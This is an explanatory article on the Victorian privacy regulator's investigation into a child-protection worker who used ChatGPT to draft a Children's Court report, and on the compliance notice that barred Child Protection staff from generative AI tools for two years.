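# The Victorian Information Commissioner's investigation of ChatGPT use in a child-protection court report

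## The court report, the privacy regulator and the sequence of events

Around September 2023, a child-protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, to help write a report for the Children's Court about a young child. The report played down the risks to the child. About a week after it went to the court, a lawyer for the worker's department noticed something wrong. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), investigated. In September 2024, it found that the department had seriously breached privacy law and ordered it to block child-protection staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools for two years. Most public information about the case comes from OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, which does not name the worker or the family.

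### Child Protection and the Children's Court

Victoria's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing runs Child Protection, the service that investigates allegations that a child is at risk of significant harm. If Child Protection concludes that the child cannot be safe at home, it applies to the Children's Court for an order. Under the department's Child Protection Manual, in *Roles and responsibilities in court proceedings* (2025), the worker presents a professional assessment to the court, and the magistrate considers it with the other evidence and makes the judgment.

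The magistrate receives much of that assessment in writing, through the Protection Application Report. According to OVIC, the report includes details of the child and family, the events that led to the application, the department's concerns, the services the family has used, the child's present circumstances, a risk assessment and a recommendation. It also covers the family's strengths and "protective factors", which make harm less likely. The law limits the report to matters relevant to whether the child needs protection. In the Child Protection Manual's *Preparing the court report* (2026), the department asks workers to explain why the child cannot be adequately protected without a court order, how likely the harm is and what its consequences would be. Workers must also give the court all the information it needs, including information that weighs against the order the department wants.

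So a fair report will often include favourable remarks about the parents, and a magistrate has to be able to rely on them as much as on the allegations.

The court first decides whether the child needs protection. If so, it chooses among several orders. It can require a person to give the court an undertaking, or make a family preservation order. For a child already in care, the department will usually recommend a family reunification order. The court can also make a "care by Secretary" order, which gives parental responsibility to the department, or a long-term care order. These orders have very different effects on a child's life, and the magistrate has to choose among them based largely on what other people have observed and written down.

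The magistrate reads the report, and the worker must also give copies to the parents, the lawyers in the case and usually a child aged 12 or over, normally at least three days before the hearing. The family therefore also sees any mistake in this official account of their private lives.

### OVIC and the law it applies

Victoria created OVIC in 2017 to put oversight of privacy, information security and freedom of information under one body, as Bushell-Embling reported in *OVIC publishes updated privacy principle guidelines* (2019). An Information Commissioner heads the office, and Sean Morrison held that position at the time of this case. Rachel Dixon, the Privacy and Data Protection Deputy Commissioner, was responsible for the investigation.

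Dixon applied the Privacy and Data Protection Act 2014 (PDP Act). The act centres on ten Information Privacy Principles (IPPs), which are rules for how public bodies handle personal information. Victoria first adopted the principles in an act of 2000, according to OVIC's *The PDP Act*. They bind ministers, departments, councils and the police, among others. Courts are exempt when they act judicially, according to OVIC's *Overview* (2020), the opening chapter of its guidelines on the principles. OVIC could examine how the department came to file the report, but not how the court handled the case.

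The Parliament of Victoria's *Privacy and Data Protection Act 2014* (2014) defines "personal information" to include facts and opinions, "whether true or not", about anyone whose identity is apparent or reasonably ascertainable. A chatbot's mistaken description of a named mother is therefore personal information, as is her date of birth. OVIC also considers that when a public employee uses ChatGPT to generate text about an identifiable person, the employer has "collected" new personal information, and the rules on collection apply to it.

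Two of the ten principles matter for this case:

- IPP 3.1 concerns quality. Whenever an organisation collects personal information, uses it or passes it on, it must take reasonable steps to see that the information is correct, complete and current.
- IPP 4.1 concerns security. An organisation must take reasonable steps to guard the personal information in its hands against loss and misuse, and to stop anyone from seeing, changing or releasing it without authority.

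Roughly, IPP 3.1 covers what came out of ChatGPT and IPP 4.1 covers what went in.

### Why "reasonable steps" points at the employer

An organisation can hold wrong information, or lose control of it, without breaching either principle, provided it took reasonable steps to prevent that. In two older cases in OVIC's *IPP 3* guidelines, the outcome depended on evidence of those steps. In one, an agency wrote to a person's old address after the person had supplied the new one. The complaint failed because the agency showed that it had a written policy, trained staff regularly and sent people forms to update their details. In the other, an agency employee took material from a job applicant's CV and posted it on a personal blog with unfavourable remarks. The agency offered no evidence that it had taught the employee anything about privacy duties, so it was assumed to have taken no reasonable steps.

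Although the blogging employee behaved far worse than whoever addressed the letter, the two outcomes differed because of what each agency had done beforehand and could prove. For the same reason, an employer that shows a worker broke the rules must also show that the rules were clear enough, that staff knew them, and that rules were an adequate safeguard.

OVIC's *IPP 4* (2019) guidelines treat the risk to the people concerned as the main consideration in deciding how much protection is enough, ahead of cost and inconvenience. Under the guidelines, organisations should also anticipate foreseeable risks and review their safeguards when they adopt new technologies. The potential harm is especially high with child-protection files, because they hold some of the most sensitive information a government keeps about anyone, and officials use it to decide where children will live.

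Section 118 of the PDP Act treats what employees do within the scope of their duties as the act of the organisation, unless the organisation can show that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. In the *Overview*, published in December 2020, OVIC cautioned that privacy training and written procedures would not automatically meet that standard. It gave the example of a council employee who, in a hurry, emails a group of ratepayers in financial difficulty and leaves all their addresses visible. The employee had completed mandatory training, and the council had a procedure that forbade this. In OVIC's analysis, the council still falls short, partly because it had not installed a cheap and readily available technical fix. The guidelines are not legally binding, but any Victorian department that read them would have known, nearly three years before the ChatGPT incident, that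 the regulator might want more than policy documents.

OVIC noted that the incident may also have involved unfair collection of information, use for an unauthorised purpose and transfer outside Victoria, each of which has its own rule. It concentrated on IPP 3.1 and IPP 4.1, which kept the inquiry on how the department managed the risks of ChatGPT in general, with the worker's conduct serving as evidence about the department's controls.

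### The test for a compliance notice

OVIC ran the investigation to decide whether to issue a compliance notice, a binding order under section 78 of the PDP Act. As OVIC sets out the test, it has three conditions:

1. The organisation has contravened one or more of the IPPs.
2. The contravention is serious, repeated or flagrant.
3. The organisation should have to take specified actions, within a specified time, to ensure that it complies.

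The Parliament of Victoria's text of section 78 defines "repeated" as on at least five separate occasions within the previous two years. It sets no minimum number for "serious" or "flagrant", so one bad incident can be enough. This mattered because OVIC could examine one court report closely but had much weaker evidence about any others.

Only the third condition concerns the present rather than the past. A department could have committed a serious breach in 2023 and still avoid a notice in 2024 if it had since fixed the problem, so OVIC had to assess the department's controls as they stood at the time of the incident and a year later.

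Failure to comply with a notice is an indictable offence, and a body corporate can be fined up to 3,000 penalty units (a penalty unit is a standard sum used to set fines). An organisation that disputes a notice has 28 days to ask the Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal for a review.

### ChatGPT in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free web tool in November 2022, and its use spread quickly. It ran on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. OVIC described the model as predicting the statistically most appropriate reply one word at a time. Whatever a user typed into the free version went to OpenAI, which could use the text to train its models or share it with third parties. If the user worked for a public body, that body could then do little to protect the information. Users could look back through their own conversations, but their employer's browsing logs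 showed only that someone had visited the site.

### From the emergency application to the published findings

The case began when Child Protection learned that the parents of a young child faced charges for sexual offences that were not against the child. Within days, Child Protection investigated, judged the child to be at risk of unacceptable harm and applied to the court by "emergency care". Under the Child Protection Manual's *Guide for managing applications by emergency care before a Bail Justice*, workers who place a child in emergency care must bring the child before the court within 24 hours, or arrange a hearing before a bail justice if they cannot. The court made interim orders that removed the child from the parents' care.

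The case then returned to court several times while Child Protection managed the interim arrangements and sought a final, long-term order. The worker, whom OVIC calls CPW1, used ChatGPT to help write the Protection Application Report for that stage "in or around September 2023", according to OVIC's compliance notice. The child was already out of the home by then, so the report was not the only thing keeping the child and parents apart, but it was part of the department's case for what should happen next.

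The worker's team manager reviewed the report and signed it off, and it went to the court. This review was the ordinary check on a worker's draft, but it did not catch the problem. OVIC does not explain why the manager approved the report.

About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, a departmental lawyer read the report and was concerned about its unusual language and whether its risk assessment was adequate. The lawyer suspected that ChatGPT had been used and alerted the local Child Protection office. By then, the court had had the report for days.

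Child Protection staff interviewed the worker and the worker's colleagues. The worker admitted using ChatGPT on the report but denied entering personal information, which the department concluded the worker had done. The department arranged with the court to withdraw the report and file a replacement, and it told the people affected. The mother, the father and the child's carer variously described feeling anxious and overwhelmed when they learned that their information had gone to OpenAI. According to OVIC, the flawed report did not change any decision that Child Protection or the court made about the child. The worker, the only person who knew what had been entered into ChatGPT, resigned, which limited how far the department could pursue the matter with them.

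The department notified OVIC in December 2023. Victorian law does not seem to have required this, since Fitzroy Legal Service's *The Law Handbook 2024* (2024) describes reporting data breaches under the PDP Act as voluntary, unlike reporting under the federal scheme. OVIC does not give the date of the hearing at which the lawyer raised concerns, so it is unclear how long the department waited.

After preliminary inquiries, OVIC opened a formal investigation in March 2024. It did so because the information and the interests at stake were sensitive, and because other public bodies might learn from the case as their own staff began using tools like ChatGPT. Investigators met senior employees of the department, sent it written questions, and reviewed policies, audit logs, internal briefs and extracts from court reports. The department had a chance to respond to a draft. Dixon signed the compliance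 notice on 3 September 2024, the department's head accepted the findings in a letter of 18 September, and OVIC published the report on 24 September.

Some press accounts get one of these dates wrong. *ChatGPT-generated report leads to GenAI ban at DFFH*, an article in the human-resources trade publication HRD, dates the worker's use of ChatGPT to December 2023. The mistake is easy to make because OVIC's summary opens with the department's notification that month, while the September date appears in the notice annexed at the back.

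The difference between September and December matters because on 25 October 2023 the department sent all staff written guidance on generative AI, which told them not to enter personal or case information into public tools. OVIC counts that guidance among the measures introduced after the incident. If the worker had used ChatGPT in December, the department could have argued that it had already told staff not to enter such information. In September, it had not yet given ordinary staff any specific rules on these tools.

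## What ChatGPT's text did to the report, and how its use was established

The worker's report recorded that the child's father had used a doll for sexual purposes. Later, in its worst passage, the report cited the same doll as evidence of a notable strength of the parents, describing them as having provided "age-appropriate toys" and so working to nurture the child's development.

The doll was plainly a risk. Listing it again as a protective factor weakened the argument for protecting the child and gave the parents undeserved credit. Leaving it out would have done less damage, because the magistrate would have missed one fact without being falsely reassured.

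The department told OVIC that the paragraph described the adults far too positively and reduced very serious behaviour to "alleged misconduct". OVIC mentions charges against the parents but no convictions, so "alleged" was fair. The problems were the word "misconduct" and the praise for the parents' care and support.

The report had other oddities throughout. Under the department's guide, court reports should be clear and concise, but some passages were ornate, with unusual sentence structure and linking words. Others were so simple that they understated the possible long-term effects on the child. Some of the spelling was American, and some sentences made no sense.

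### Whether the worker used ChatGPT

OVIC based its conclusion that the worker had used ChatGPT on the many signs of it in the text and on the worker's admission. The admission is the stronger evidence. OVIC also argued that the treatment of the doll was so inappropriate that no human practitioner could reasonably be expected to have written it. This is too strong as an argument on its own, because a human practitioner left the passage in and a manager signed it off. The department hedged about what had damaged the risk assessment, attributing the damage to "potential ChatGPT use and/or poor practice".

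The worker had no obvious reason to confess falsely, and the finding that they used ChatGPT is secure. But it doesn't establish which sentences came from ChatGPT. The worker said they used it to save time and make work look more professional, for instance by turning dot points into full paragraphs, and claimed to have checked and changed the results. Any sentence could be the worker's, ChatGPT's or a mixture.

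### Whether the worker entered names and case details

Establishing what the worker had typed was much harder, because the department's logs recorded only visits to the site. The prompts and replies stayed in the worker's ChatGPT account, which the department could not view even if the worker had logged in on a work computer.

That account history might have settled the question, but OVIC does not mention anyone asking for it. It also does not list an interview with the worker among its investigative steps, so the worker's denial apparently reached OVIC through the department. The heading of section 79 of the PDP Act describes a power to compel documents or the attendance of witnesses. That power may not have been much use against a former employee's ChatGPT account or an overseas company, but OVIC's report does not discuss trying to use it.

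The worker claimed to remove names and identifying information before using ChatGPT. OVIC found on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it thought this more likely than not, that the worker had entered personal information, including names. It gave five grounds, which vary a good deal in strength:

1. *There were signs of ChatGPT throughout the report.* This is weak evidence on the point in dispute. It suggests that the worker used the tool a lot, but says little about what the worker typed.
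2. *The passages with those signs often contained names and other personal information.* This is moderate evidence. It fits a worker who pasted in names, but also one who used placeholders and filled them in afterwards.
3. *The worker wanted to save time, and would have lost time by removing details and putting them back.* This is weak for names, which anyone can swap in a minute with a word processor. It is better for the rest of the case details, since ChatGPT could hardly have written useful paragraphs about a family without being given some facts about it.
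4. *The worker did not notice or fix the strange content, which casts doubt on how careful the worker was.* This is moderate evidence. It badly damages the claim to have checked ChatGPT's output. But taking out names is a simpler job than judging a risk assessment, and someone could do the one properly and the other badly.
5. *Colleagues told the department that the worker had demonstrated ChatGPT to them by entering client names.* This is the strongest ground, because it is the only evidence from people who saw what the worker typed. It concerns other occasions, though, and OVIC relied on the department's interviews for it.

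Together, this evidence is enough for a finding on the balance of probabilities. Without the colleagues' account, the finding about names would be fairly weak. OVIC's media release omits the qualification and states as fact that names were entered. Even after accepting the breach, the department maintained that nobody could definitively confirm that they were.

Leaving out the names, as the worker claimed to have done, would not necessarily have kept the family's personal information out of ChatGPT, because the legal test is whether someone could reasonably work out who the people are. That depends on how much detail is left, who has the text, and what else they know or can look up. A neighbour, or anyone who had read about the charges, might be able to identify the family from a description of a young child, two parents facing particular charges, the hearing dates and the carer's relationship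 to the family. OVIC did not have to decide whether this family was identifiable without names, because it had already found that the worker entered the names.

Recent experiments suggest that the concern is realistic. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people, removed all personal names and asked AI models to identify the speakers. They then took a sample of the interviews whose speakers the models had identified correctly and masked the other named entities as well. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the sample. That figure does not carry over to child-protection files, because the sample excluded interviews whose speakers the models had failed to identify, and Wen and Li chose people who had public web pages. Most families in Child Protection's files presumably have a much smaller public presence.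 But the result does show that people can still be identifiable after their names are deleted.

### Whether ChatGPT lacked understanding or lacked the facts

OVIC explains the doll passage by saying that the worker gave ChatGPT information about the case and ChatGPT "failed to properly understand the relevant context". Deputy Commissioner Dixon raised the issue of context again at a parliamentary hearing in November 2024. She considered general-purpose AI tools too unreliable to trust because context is critical to understanding their risks, according to the transcript (Integrity and Oversight Committee, *Performance of the Victorian Integrity Agencies 2022/23*, 2024).

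*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, gives some support to OVIC's explanation. It found that language models could help caseworkers trace themes across a case, but could not correctly identify the case notes relevant to the agency's goals for a family, and did worse on complex cases. This is a different task from drafting a court report, so the study makes OVIC's explanation plausible but does not confirm it.

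Nobody investigating the case saw the prompts, and ChatGPT can only have misunderstood the context if the worker supplied it. The worker may have written the report section by section, with notes for the part on the parents' strengths that included something like "age-appropriate toys" but not what the father had done. In that case, ChatGPT would have turned an incomplete list into a confident paragraph, much as the worker had asked. This is an inference, but it fits the worker's description of expanding dot points, and nothing OVIC published rules it out.

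The words "alleged misconduct" in the offending paragraph are some evidence for OVIC's version, since they may have come from an accusation the worker described to ChatGPT. The worker may instead have added them later. Even if ChatGPT wrote them, they do not show that the prompt connected the accusation with the doll.

A better model might detect a contradiction in a full case file, but no model can take account of a fact it isn't given. Pasting more of the file into a public chatbot discloses more private information, yet a worker who removes sensitive details to protect privacy may remove the ones that would have prevented the mistake.

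Whichever version is right, the worker had the full facts, and the finished report contained both descriptions of the doll. A careful read of the whole report should have been enough to catch the conflict.

### The harm to the court's information and the harm to the family's privacy

The inaccurate report and the disclosure to OpenAI are best considered separately, because the evidence for them differs and they had different consequences.

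OVIC pointed out that, whatever the worker typed into ChatGPT, they collected personal information from its output, used it in the report and gave it to the court. That information was inaccurate about the parents' actions, their care of the child and the risks the child faced. The department acknowledged that downplaying the danger could have led Child Protection to intervene too little to stop continuing harm.

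The report's inaccuracy was a serious danger, but as far as anyone found, it caused no harm, because the report changed no decision about the child.

The department could not take back what the worker had sent to OpenAI by withdrawing the report. OVIC found that this included highly personal information about the mother, the father, the carer and the child, and that OpenAI alone then controlled any further use of it. The three adults said that learning about this disclosure distressed them. OVIC established this distress and the loss of control over the information, but it does not report that OpenAI passed the information to anyone else or that any outsider used it against the family.

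That loss of control may be permanent. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) warns that a tool's owner may keep what users enter indefinitely and that a public body may have no way to extract it. Text that would have been hard to connect with a family in 2023 may become easier to connect as search and AI tools improve.

### The review of 796 cases

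The worker told the department that they had also used ChatGPT for notes in the client database, letters to clients and two other court reports, and that they had used it regularly for around a month before the incident. But colleagues indicated that the team had known about the worker's use for three or four months, possibly longer. Nobody else on the team admitted to using it.

The department responded by reviewing all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled within a 12-month period. Senior Child Protection employees checked the files against the practice manual. They looked for signs of ChatGPT use, and also for poor practice more generally because the department was concerned about how thoroughly the unit assessed risk and intervened. The review's main practical purpose was to find closed cases that Child Protection needed to reopen.

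The reviewers identified 100 cases, about one in eight, with indicators that someone may have used ChatGPT. The documents included court reports, case notes, case plans and risk assessments. The reviewers considered that none of the suspected uses had the same potential effect on a risk assessment as the doll passage.

The figure of 100 should be treated with caution. The reviewers told OVIC that they often could not tell whether bad content came from ChatGPT or from the unit's ordinary failings, and different reviewers sometimes reached different conclusions. Research on detecting AI text supports this caution. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants were right only 50–52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

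Experience with AI writing tools makes a large difference, however. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked nine people to sort human-written articles from AI-generated ones. The four who seldom or never wrote with AI caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. The five who often wrote with AI caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. The inexperienced readers tended to treat any "fancy" vocabulary as a sign of AI, which is uncomfortably similar to the "sophisticated language" on the department's list of indicators.

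OVIC does not say how familiar the department's reviewers were with AI writing. At the inexperienced readers' error rate, they would have flagged about 400 of the 796 cases even if nobody had used ChatGPT. They evidently flagged fewer than that. But even the experienced readers' error rate would produce around 30 false alarms if every file were written by humans. These comparisons are rough, since Russell and colleagues used magazine and newspaper articles, and a child-protection case contains many documents. The reviewers will also have missed some AI text, especially if workers edited it well, so the true number could be lower or higher than 100.

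The extracts that OVIC published also vary in strength as evidence of ChatGPT use. One praises a woman's "unwavering dedication to the child's wellbeing" and calls the family's strengths "a testament to the support system". The experienced readers in the article study recognised "testament" as a word that AI overuses, so it is reasonable to suspect AI use in this extract. Another extract says that two separated parents communicate well and that the mother will watch the children's behaviours closely. It is a little stiff, but it uses Australian spelling and many social workers could have written it.

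A third extract describes a filthy home with pizza boxes, mildew, "trash cans" and a "musty odor". The American vocabulary is suspicious in a Victorian case file, but the content is more worrying. If a worker gave ChatGPT a brief note about an untidy house and it added the details, the file would contain invented observations that counted against the parents. The error in the doll passage favoured the parents, but there is no reason to expect that every error would. OVIC does not say whether the description of the house was accurate.

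The department gave OVIC only nine examples from the review. OVIC does not explain how the department chose them, so we cannot generalize from them to the other flagged cases. OVIC agreed with the department that none was as harmful as the doll passage, but it thought the examples suggested that ChatGPT had contributed to more documents and that personal information had probably been entered into it in the process.

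So 100 is the number of suspicious cases across a whole unit. It does not show that the worker personally wrote 100 documents with ChatGPT, or that 100 families had their information disclosed.

### Access to ChatGPT across the department

The department also searched its audit logs for July to December 2023 to find out how many employees were using ChatGPT across the whole department. Nearly 900 people, almost 13% of a workforce of around 7,000, had opened the ChatGPT website on a departmental device.

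The number of people who opened the site is more reliable than the number of flagged cases, but it is much less informative. Someone who visited once counts the same as someone who pasted in client files every day. The logs also missed anyone who used ChatGPT on a personal phone or home computer, which a worker hiding their use might well have preferred. The logs therefore cannot be used to establish how much misuse there was, or even a minimum.

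In April 2024 the department's chief information officer emailed the nearly 900 people to ask for examples of "the constructive and safe use of GenAI in the department's work". Ten replied, mentioning translation, looking for resources and explanations, writing documents and essays, study, and generating a macro (a small automation script) for Outlook.

The email was unlikely to uncover misuse because it came from management, asked for good examples, and went to people the department had identified from their browsing records. Anyone who had entered a client's details had good reason to ignore it, but so did anyone who was busy, so the lack of a reply from the other 890 or so people is not evidence of wrongdoing. OVIC drew the narrower conclusion that the department did not know what its staff were using ChatGPT for, how much they were using it, or whether that use was appropriate.

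## Why the department was found in breach, and what it was ordered to do

The department told OVIC that the worker had broken several provisions of its technology policy. That was probably true, but it did little to help the department's case, because OVIC wanted to know what the department had done beforehand to prevent such violations and whether that was enough for an agency that handles child-protection files.

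### How much protection the files needed

OVIC considered how much information the department held and how sensitive it was, what could happen to people if the information was wrong or got out, and whether the department could have foreseen the risk.

The sensitivity and the possible consequences were easy to judge in child protection. In its IPP 3 guidelines, OVIC expects more of an organisation when a mistake could seriously harm someone. One of its examples is a New Zealand case in which the child-welfare agency wrongly noted that a father had convictions for sexual abuse.

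The department could have argued that a risk assessment is a professional opinion, which is not accurate or inaccurate in the way an address is, but it does not seem to have done so. Under the same guidelines, OVIC treats an opinion as inaccurate if it rests on wrong facts, but an organisation is usually not in breach if it took the competing facts into account. The praise for the "age-appropriate toys" would fail that test, because the fact that contradicted it was elsewhere in the same report.

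It is harder to say whether the department could have foreseen the risk. OVIC concluded in one sentence that the department should have known about the privacy risks of ChatGPT, but in September 2023 ChatGPT had been public for only ten months. No Australian privacy commissioner had yet made findings about an employee's use of generative AI at work, according to the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth in *GenAI in the workplace*. OVIC's *Public Statement* on ChatGPT, which told public bodies to ensure that staff did not use personal information with it, dates from February 2024, so the department could fairly have complained that the rule came after the incident.

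In May 2023, about four months before the worker wrote the report, the department held three education sessions for managers and leaders that covered data security, privacy and other risks of generative AI. The department cited these sessions to show that it had controls, but they are also the best evidence that it already knew about the risk.

### The controls in September 2023

The department gave OVIC this list of controls that it had in place at the time:

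- its Acceptable Use of Technology Policy
- e-learning modules on privacy and security awareness
- the department's values
- the code of conduct for Victorian public servants
- human rights legislation and an e-learning module about it
- the three sessions for managers and leaders in May 2023

Only the May sessions dealt with generative AI. The department had no specific rules on when staff could use it, had not trained ordinary staff in it, and had no technical controls to restrict access.

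A decent argument for the department is that a child-protection worker shouldn't need a special ChatGPT policy to know that client names must not go to an outside company. OVIC replied that staff could not be expected to work out from general material whether they could use such a new tool, or how. The behaviour of the worker's team gives this reply some support. If the colleagues' account is right, the worker openly showed them how to use ChatGPT with client names, and OVIC does not mention anyone raising a concern. Despite the general rules, people in that team apparently didn't think of ChatGPT as an outside company.

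General privacy rules were even less useful against inaccurate text. OVIC pointed out that users may overlook ChatGPT's mistakes because they can look convincing and authoritative. An ordinary worker would not have learned this from anything on the department's list.

The department said the May sessions were meant to equip managers to discuss the risks with their teams, but OVIC did not think this was an effective way to educate the workforce. The worker's colleagues had known about the ChatGPT use for three or four months, possibly longer, so it probably began around the time of those sessions. This team needed to hear about the risks, but OVIC does not say whether its manager attended.

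The department's list oddly omits the team manager's review of the report, which was the existing check most directly aimed at accuracy. OVIC does not assess that review either, which leaves a gap in its reasoning on accuracy. The department could have argued that having a second person read every court report, however it was drafted, was a reasonable step under IPP 3.1. That argument would have been hard to win after a manager had signed off a report that contradicted itself, but the law does not require reasonable steps to work every time. The omission does not affect OVIC's reasoning on security, because a manager who reads a finished report cannot see what the worker typed into ChatGPT.

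OVIC found that the department had breached both principles by failing to take reasonable steps against the risks of staff using ChatGPT. These were the department's own failures, so the worker's disobedience did not excuse them.

### Whether the breaches were serious

OVIC's *Regulatory Action Policy 2022-25* (2022) lists the factors that make a breach serious. They include the type and amount of information, the vulnerability of the people affected, the extent and likelihood of harm, the effect on public trust, whether anyone acted recklessly or deliberately, and whether the problem is isolated or systemic.

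OVIC relied on the nature of the information and the impacts of the incident, rather than going through each of these factors. Some of the other factors favoured the department: OVIC had confirmed the breach for only one family, no decision about the child had changed, and nothing suggests that the department meant to expose anyone's information. But "serious" seems right, because the case involved a very vulnerable child and, without any controls aimed at ChatGPT, the same thing could have happened with any worker. OVIC did not call the breaches flagrant, a term its policy reserves for conspicuous or obvious failures.

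### What the department did afterwards

Under its policy, OVIC ordinarily serves a compliance notice after an investigation only if it is not satisfied that the organisation has remedied the breach or brought its practices into line. The department had about a year to do that between the incident and the notice.

The department's main response was the guidance of 25 October 2023, which would prevent a repeat of the incident if staff followed it. According to OVIC, the guidance had two "critical rules". Staff had to be able to explain, justify and take ownership of their advice and decisions, and they had to assume that anything they typed into a public tool could become public. The department also told them not to enter any client or case information, not to rely on generative AI as the only input to their work, and not to use it for complex or sensitive queries, including those about child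 protection.

OVIC considered the content of the guidance "broadly fit for purpose" but criticised it on two points. The department had weakened its prohibitions by also telling staff to conduct their own risk assessments and balance the benefits against the risks. That makes it easier for a busy worker to decide that a case is an exception. The guidance also permitted some use of generative AI without giving real-life examples of good or bad use.

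To get staff to read its guidance, the department listed it in a staff newsletter on 20 November and a managers' newsletter on 29 January 2024, and two deputy secretaries emailed their own units to promote it. The department said in the guidance that staff needed the skills to write good prompts, decide what to trust and recognise bias. OVIC found no evidence that the department had taught them these skills.

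The department also pointed to two "Lunch and Learn" sessions. About 550 people attended the first, in October 2023, and 500 attended the second, in March 2024, or 7–8% of the workforce each time. The October session was mainly about phishing and included one bullet point on the risks and limitations of generative AI. The March session was mainly about how hackers use AI, but the presenters also covered the guidance, with a real example of someone entering personal information, and gave tips on ChatGPT's privacy settings.

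After its April 2024 email to the nearly 900 people who had opened ChatGPT, the department began to monitor its logs continuously and to send automatic reminders of the rules to staff who used particular AI tools. The reminders were probably the best of the new measures, because they reached the people who most needed them. But staff received them only after visiting a tool, and the department still could not see what anyone had typed.

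The department told OVIC that it could block websites it chose, but OVIC found no evidence that it had blocked any generative AI tool. This is probably the weakest part of the department's case, because OVIC's IPP 4 guidelines let organisations take the cost and difficulty of a safeguard into account, and the department could already block websites.

### Why OVIC would not rely on written rules

An organisation cannot guarantee that its staff will read, understand and follow a policy, but it can usually check whether they follow it. In its IPP 4 guidelines, OVIC advises organisations to build systems that can detect security incidents, and warns that audit logs are only effective if people can interpret them and do use them. The department's logs could not show whether staff had obeyed the most important rule in its guidance, the ban on entering client information, so a worker could have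 broken it repeatedly without the department finding out.

The department discovered the problem with this report only because a lawyer noticed its strange wording. A worker who edited ChatGPT's text more carefully could have disclosed just as much information without leaving a visible sign.

OVIC concluded that the potential harm in child protection was "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone", and that the department needed to block access.

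This argument has limits, because Child Protection depends on plenty of rules that it cannot monitor, such as the rule against discussing cases with friends. ChatGPT is different because a worker can disclose a whole file in seconds while trying to do their job well, and the department can easily make that harder. Blocking ChatGPT on the department's systems does not stop anyone from using it on a personal phone, so OVIC had to rely on another written rule for that.

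OVIC also did not try to estimate what child-protection workers would lose, although its IPP 4 guidelines list a safeguard's negative consequences among the things to weigh. The worker had used ChatGPT partly to save time, and others may have found harmless ways to do the same. But the department had given OVIC little evidence of such benefits, since only ten people had answered its request for examples of good use.

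### What the department accepted and what it disputed

Peta McCannon, the department's Secretary (its most senior public servant), replied to the final report on 18 September 2024. She accepted that a worker had used ChatGPT without authorisation on a court report, that the department should have done more, and that it had breached IPP 3.1 and IPP 4.1. But she disputed or played down much of the evidence, and some of her objections are stronger than others.

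OVIC found only that the worker had probably entered personal information into ChatGPT, and the department's own investigation had reached the same conclusion before OVIC became involved. McCannon was correct that nobody could definitively confirm this, but her point didn't contradict OVIC's finding, and it was a retreat from her department's earlier position.

McCannon wrote in her letter that OVIC had not found that any staff used generative AI to produce content for sensitive work. OVIC rejected this in its executive summary, writing that "the report presents the opposite". It had found that the worker used ChatGPT to generate content for a child-protection report that went to the Children's Court, which is among the department's most sensitive work. McCannon had accepted this finding earlier in the same letter. She may have meant that OVIC made no such finding about any *other* staff,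 which would be more defensible because nobody else on the team admitted using ChatGPT, but she did not write that. Even then, OVIC thought the nine extracts it saw from the wider review suggested that ChatGPT had contributed to more documents.

The department said that the incident was isolated and that the use of generative AI was "not prolific". But the worker had admitted using ChatGPT on two other court reports, as well as on case notes and letters. The incident was isolated only in the sense that nobody had found another report with such a dangerous error. OVIC called the use of these tools across the department "reasonably common". Neither "not prolific" nor "reasonably common" means much without a definition, but the department knew too little about what its staff were doing to reassure anyone.

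OVIC agreed that no decisions had been affected for the child in this case. McCannon went further and wrote that paragraph 70 of the report confirmed that possible ChatGPT use had not affected any decisions in the cases covered by the wider review. The paragraph does not support this. OVIC records there only the reviewers' view that no other suspected use had the same potential impact on a risk assessment as the original report. A document with less potential impact could still influence a decision. The department may have had better evidence from its review, but McCannon did not cite any, and OVIC does not say how many closed cases, if any, needed further action.

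McCannon also agreed with OVIC that poorly checked output from an AI tool posed a significant risk to the quality of information, even if the tool was secure and approved. She named Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that an organisation can run within its own managed systems.

### The six actions

OVIC served the notice on 3 September 2024. It required six actions:

| Action | What the department had to do | Dates |
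|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct Child Protection staff not to use web-based generative AI text tools, or tools that connect to an outside AI service, in their official duties | By 17 September 2024, extended to 24 September |
| 2 | Block 15 named tools for Child Protection staff | From 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026 |
| 3 | Scan regularly for similar new tools so that it could block them | From 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026 |
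| 4 | Prevent Child Protection staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot | From 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026 |
| 5 | Tell OVIC when it had implemented each of actions 1–4, and how | On implementation |
| 6 | Report to OVIC on how well actions 1–4 were working | 3 March and 3 September in both 2025 and 2026 |

The 15 tools included general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and writing aids, such as Grammarly, QuillBot and Wordtune. Including the writing aids makes the list more useful, because a worker might think of them as spell-checkers rather than chatbots, and the worker in this case said they had wanted to make their writing look more professional.

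OVIC let the department use either or both of two kinds of block. One refuses connections to a service's IP addresses, and the other stops computers from looking up a site's address from its name. Both block the whole site, so the department did not need to see what staff typed. A fixed list of blocked sites would soon have gone out of date as new tools appeared, which is why the scanning in action 3 matters.

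Action 4 is harder to explain on privacy grounds alone. Microsoft 365 Copilot can run inside an organisation's own systems, so using it need not mean losing control of information, as happened when the worker gave information to OpenAI. OVIC does not give a separate reason for including it. The likely reason is accuracy, which McCannon had conceded was a problem even with secure tools. An approved assistant can still describe a risk to a child as a strength of the parents.

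The order applied only to Child Protection staff, although OVIC had found that the department failed to manage ChatGPT use by "its staff" generally and had noted that many other parts of the department handle personal and sensitive information. Staff elsewhere could continue under the October guidance. The narrower order is consistent with OVIC's case for a ban, which rested on the special dangers of child protection, but it left a sizeable gap because it did not address the weak controls in the rest of the department.

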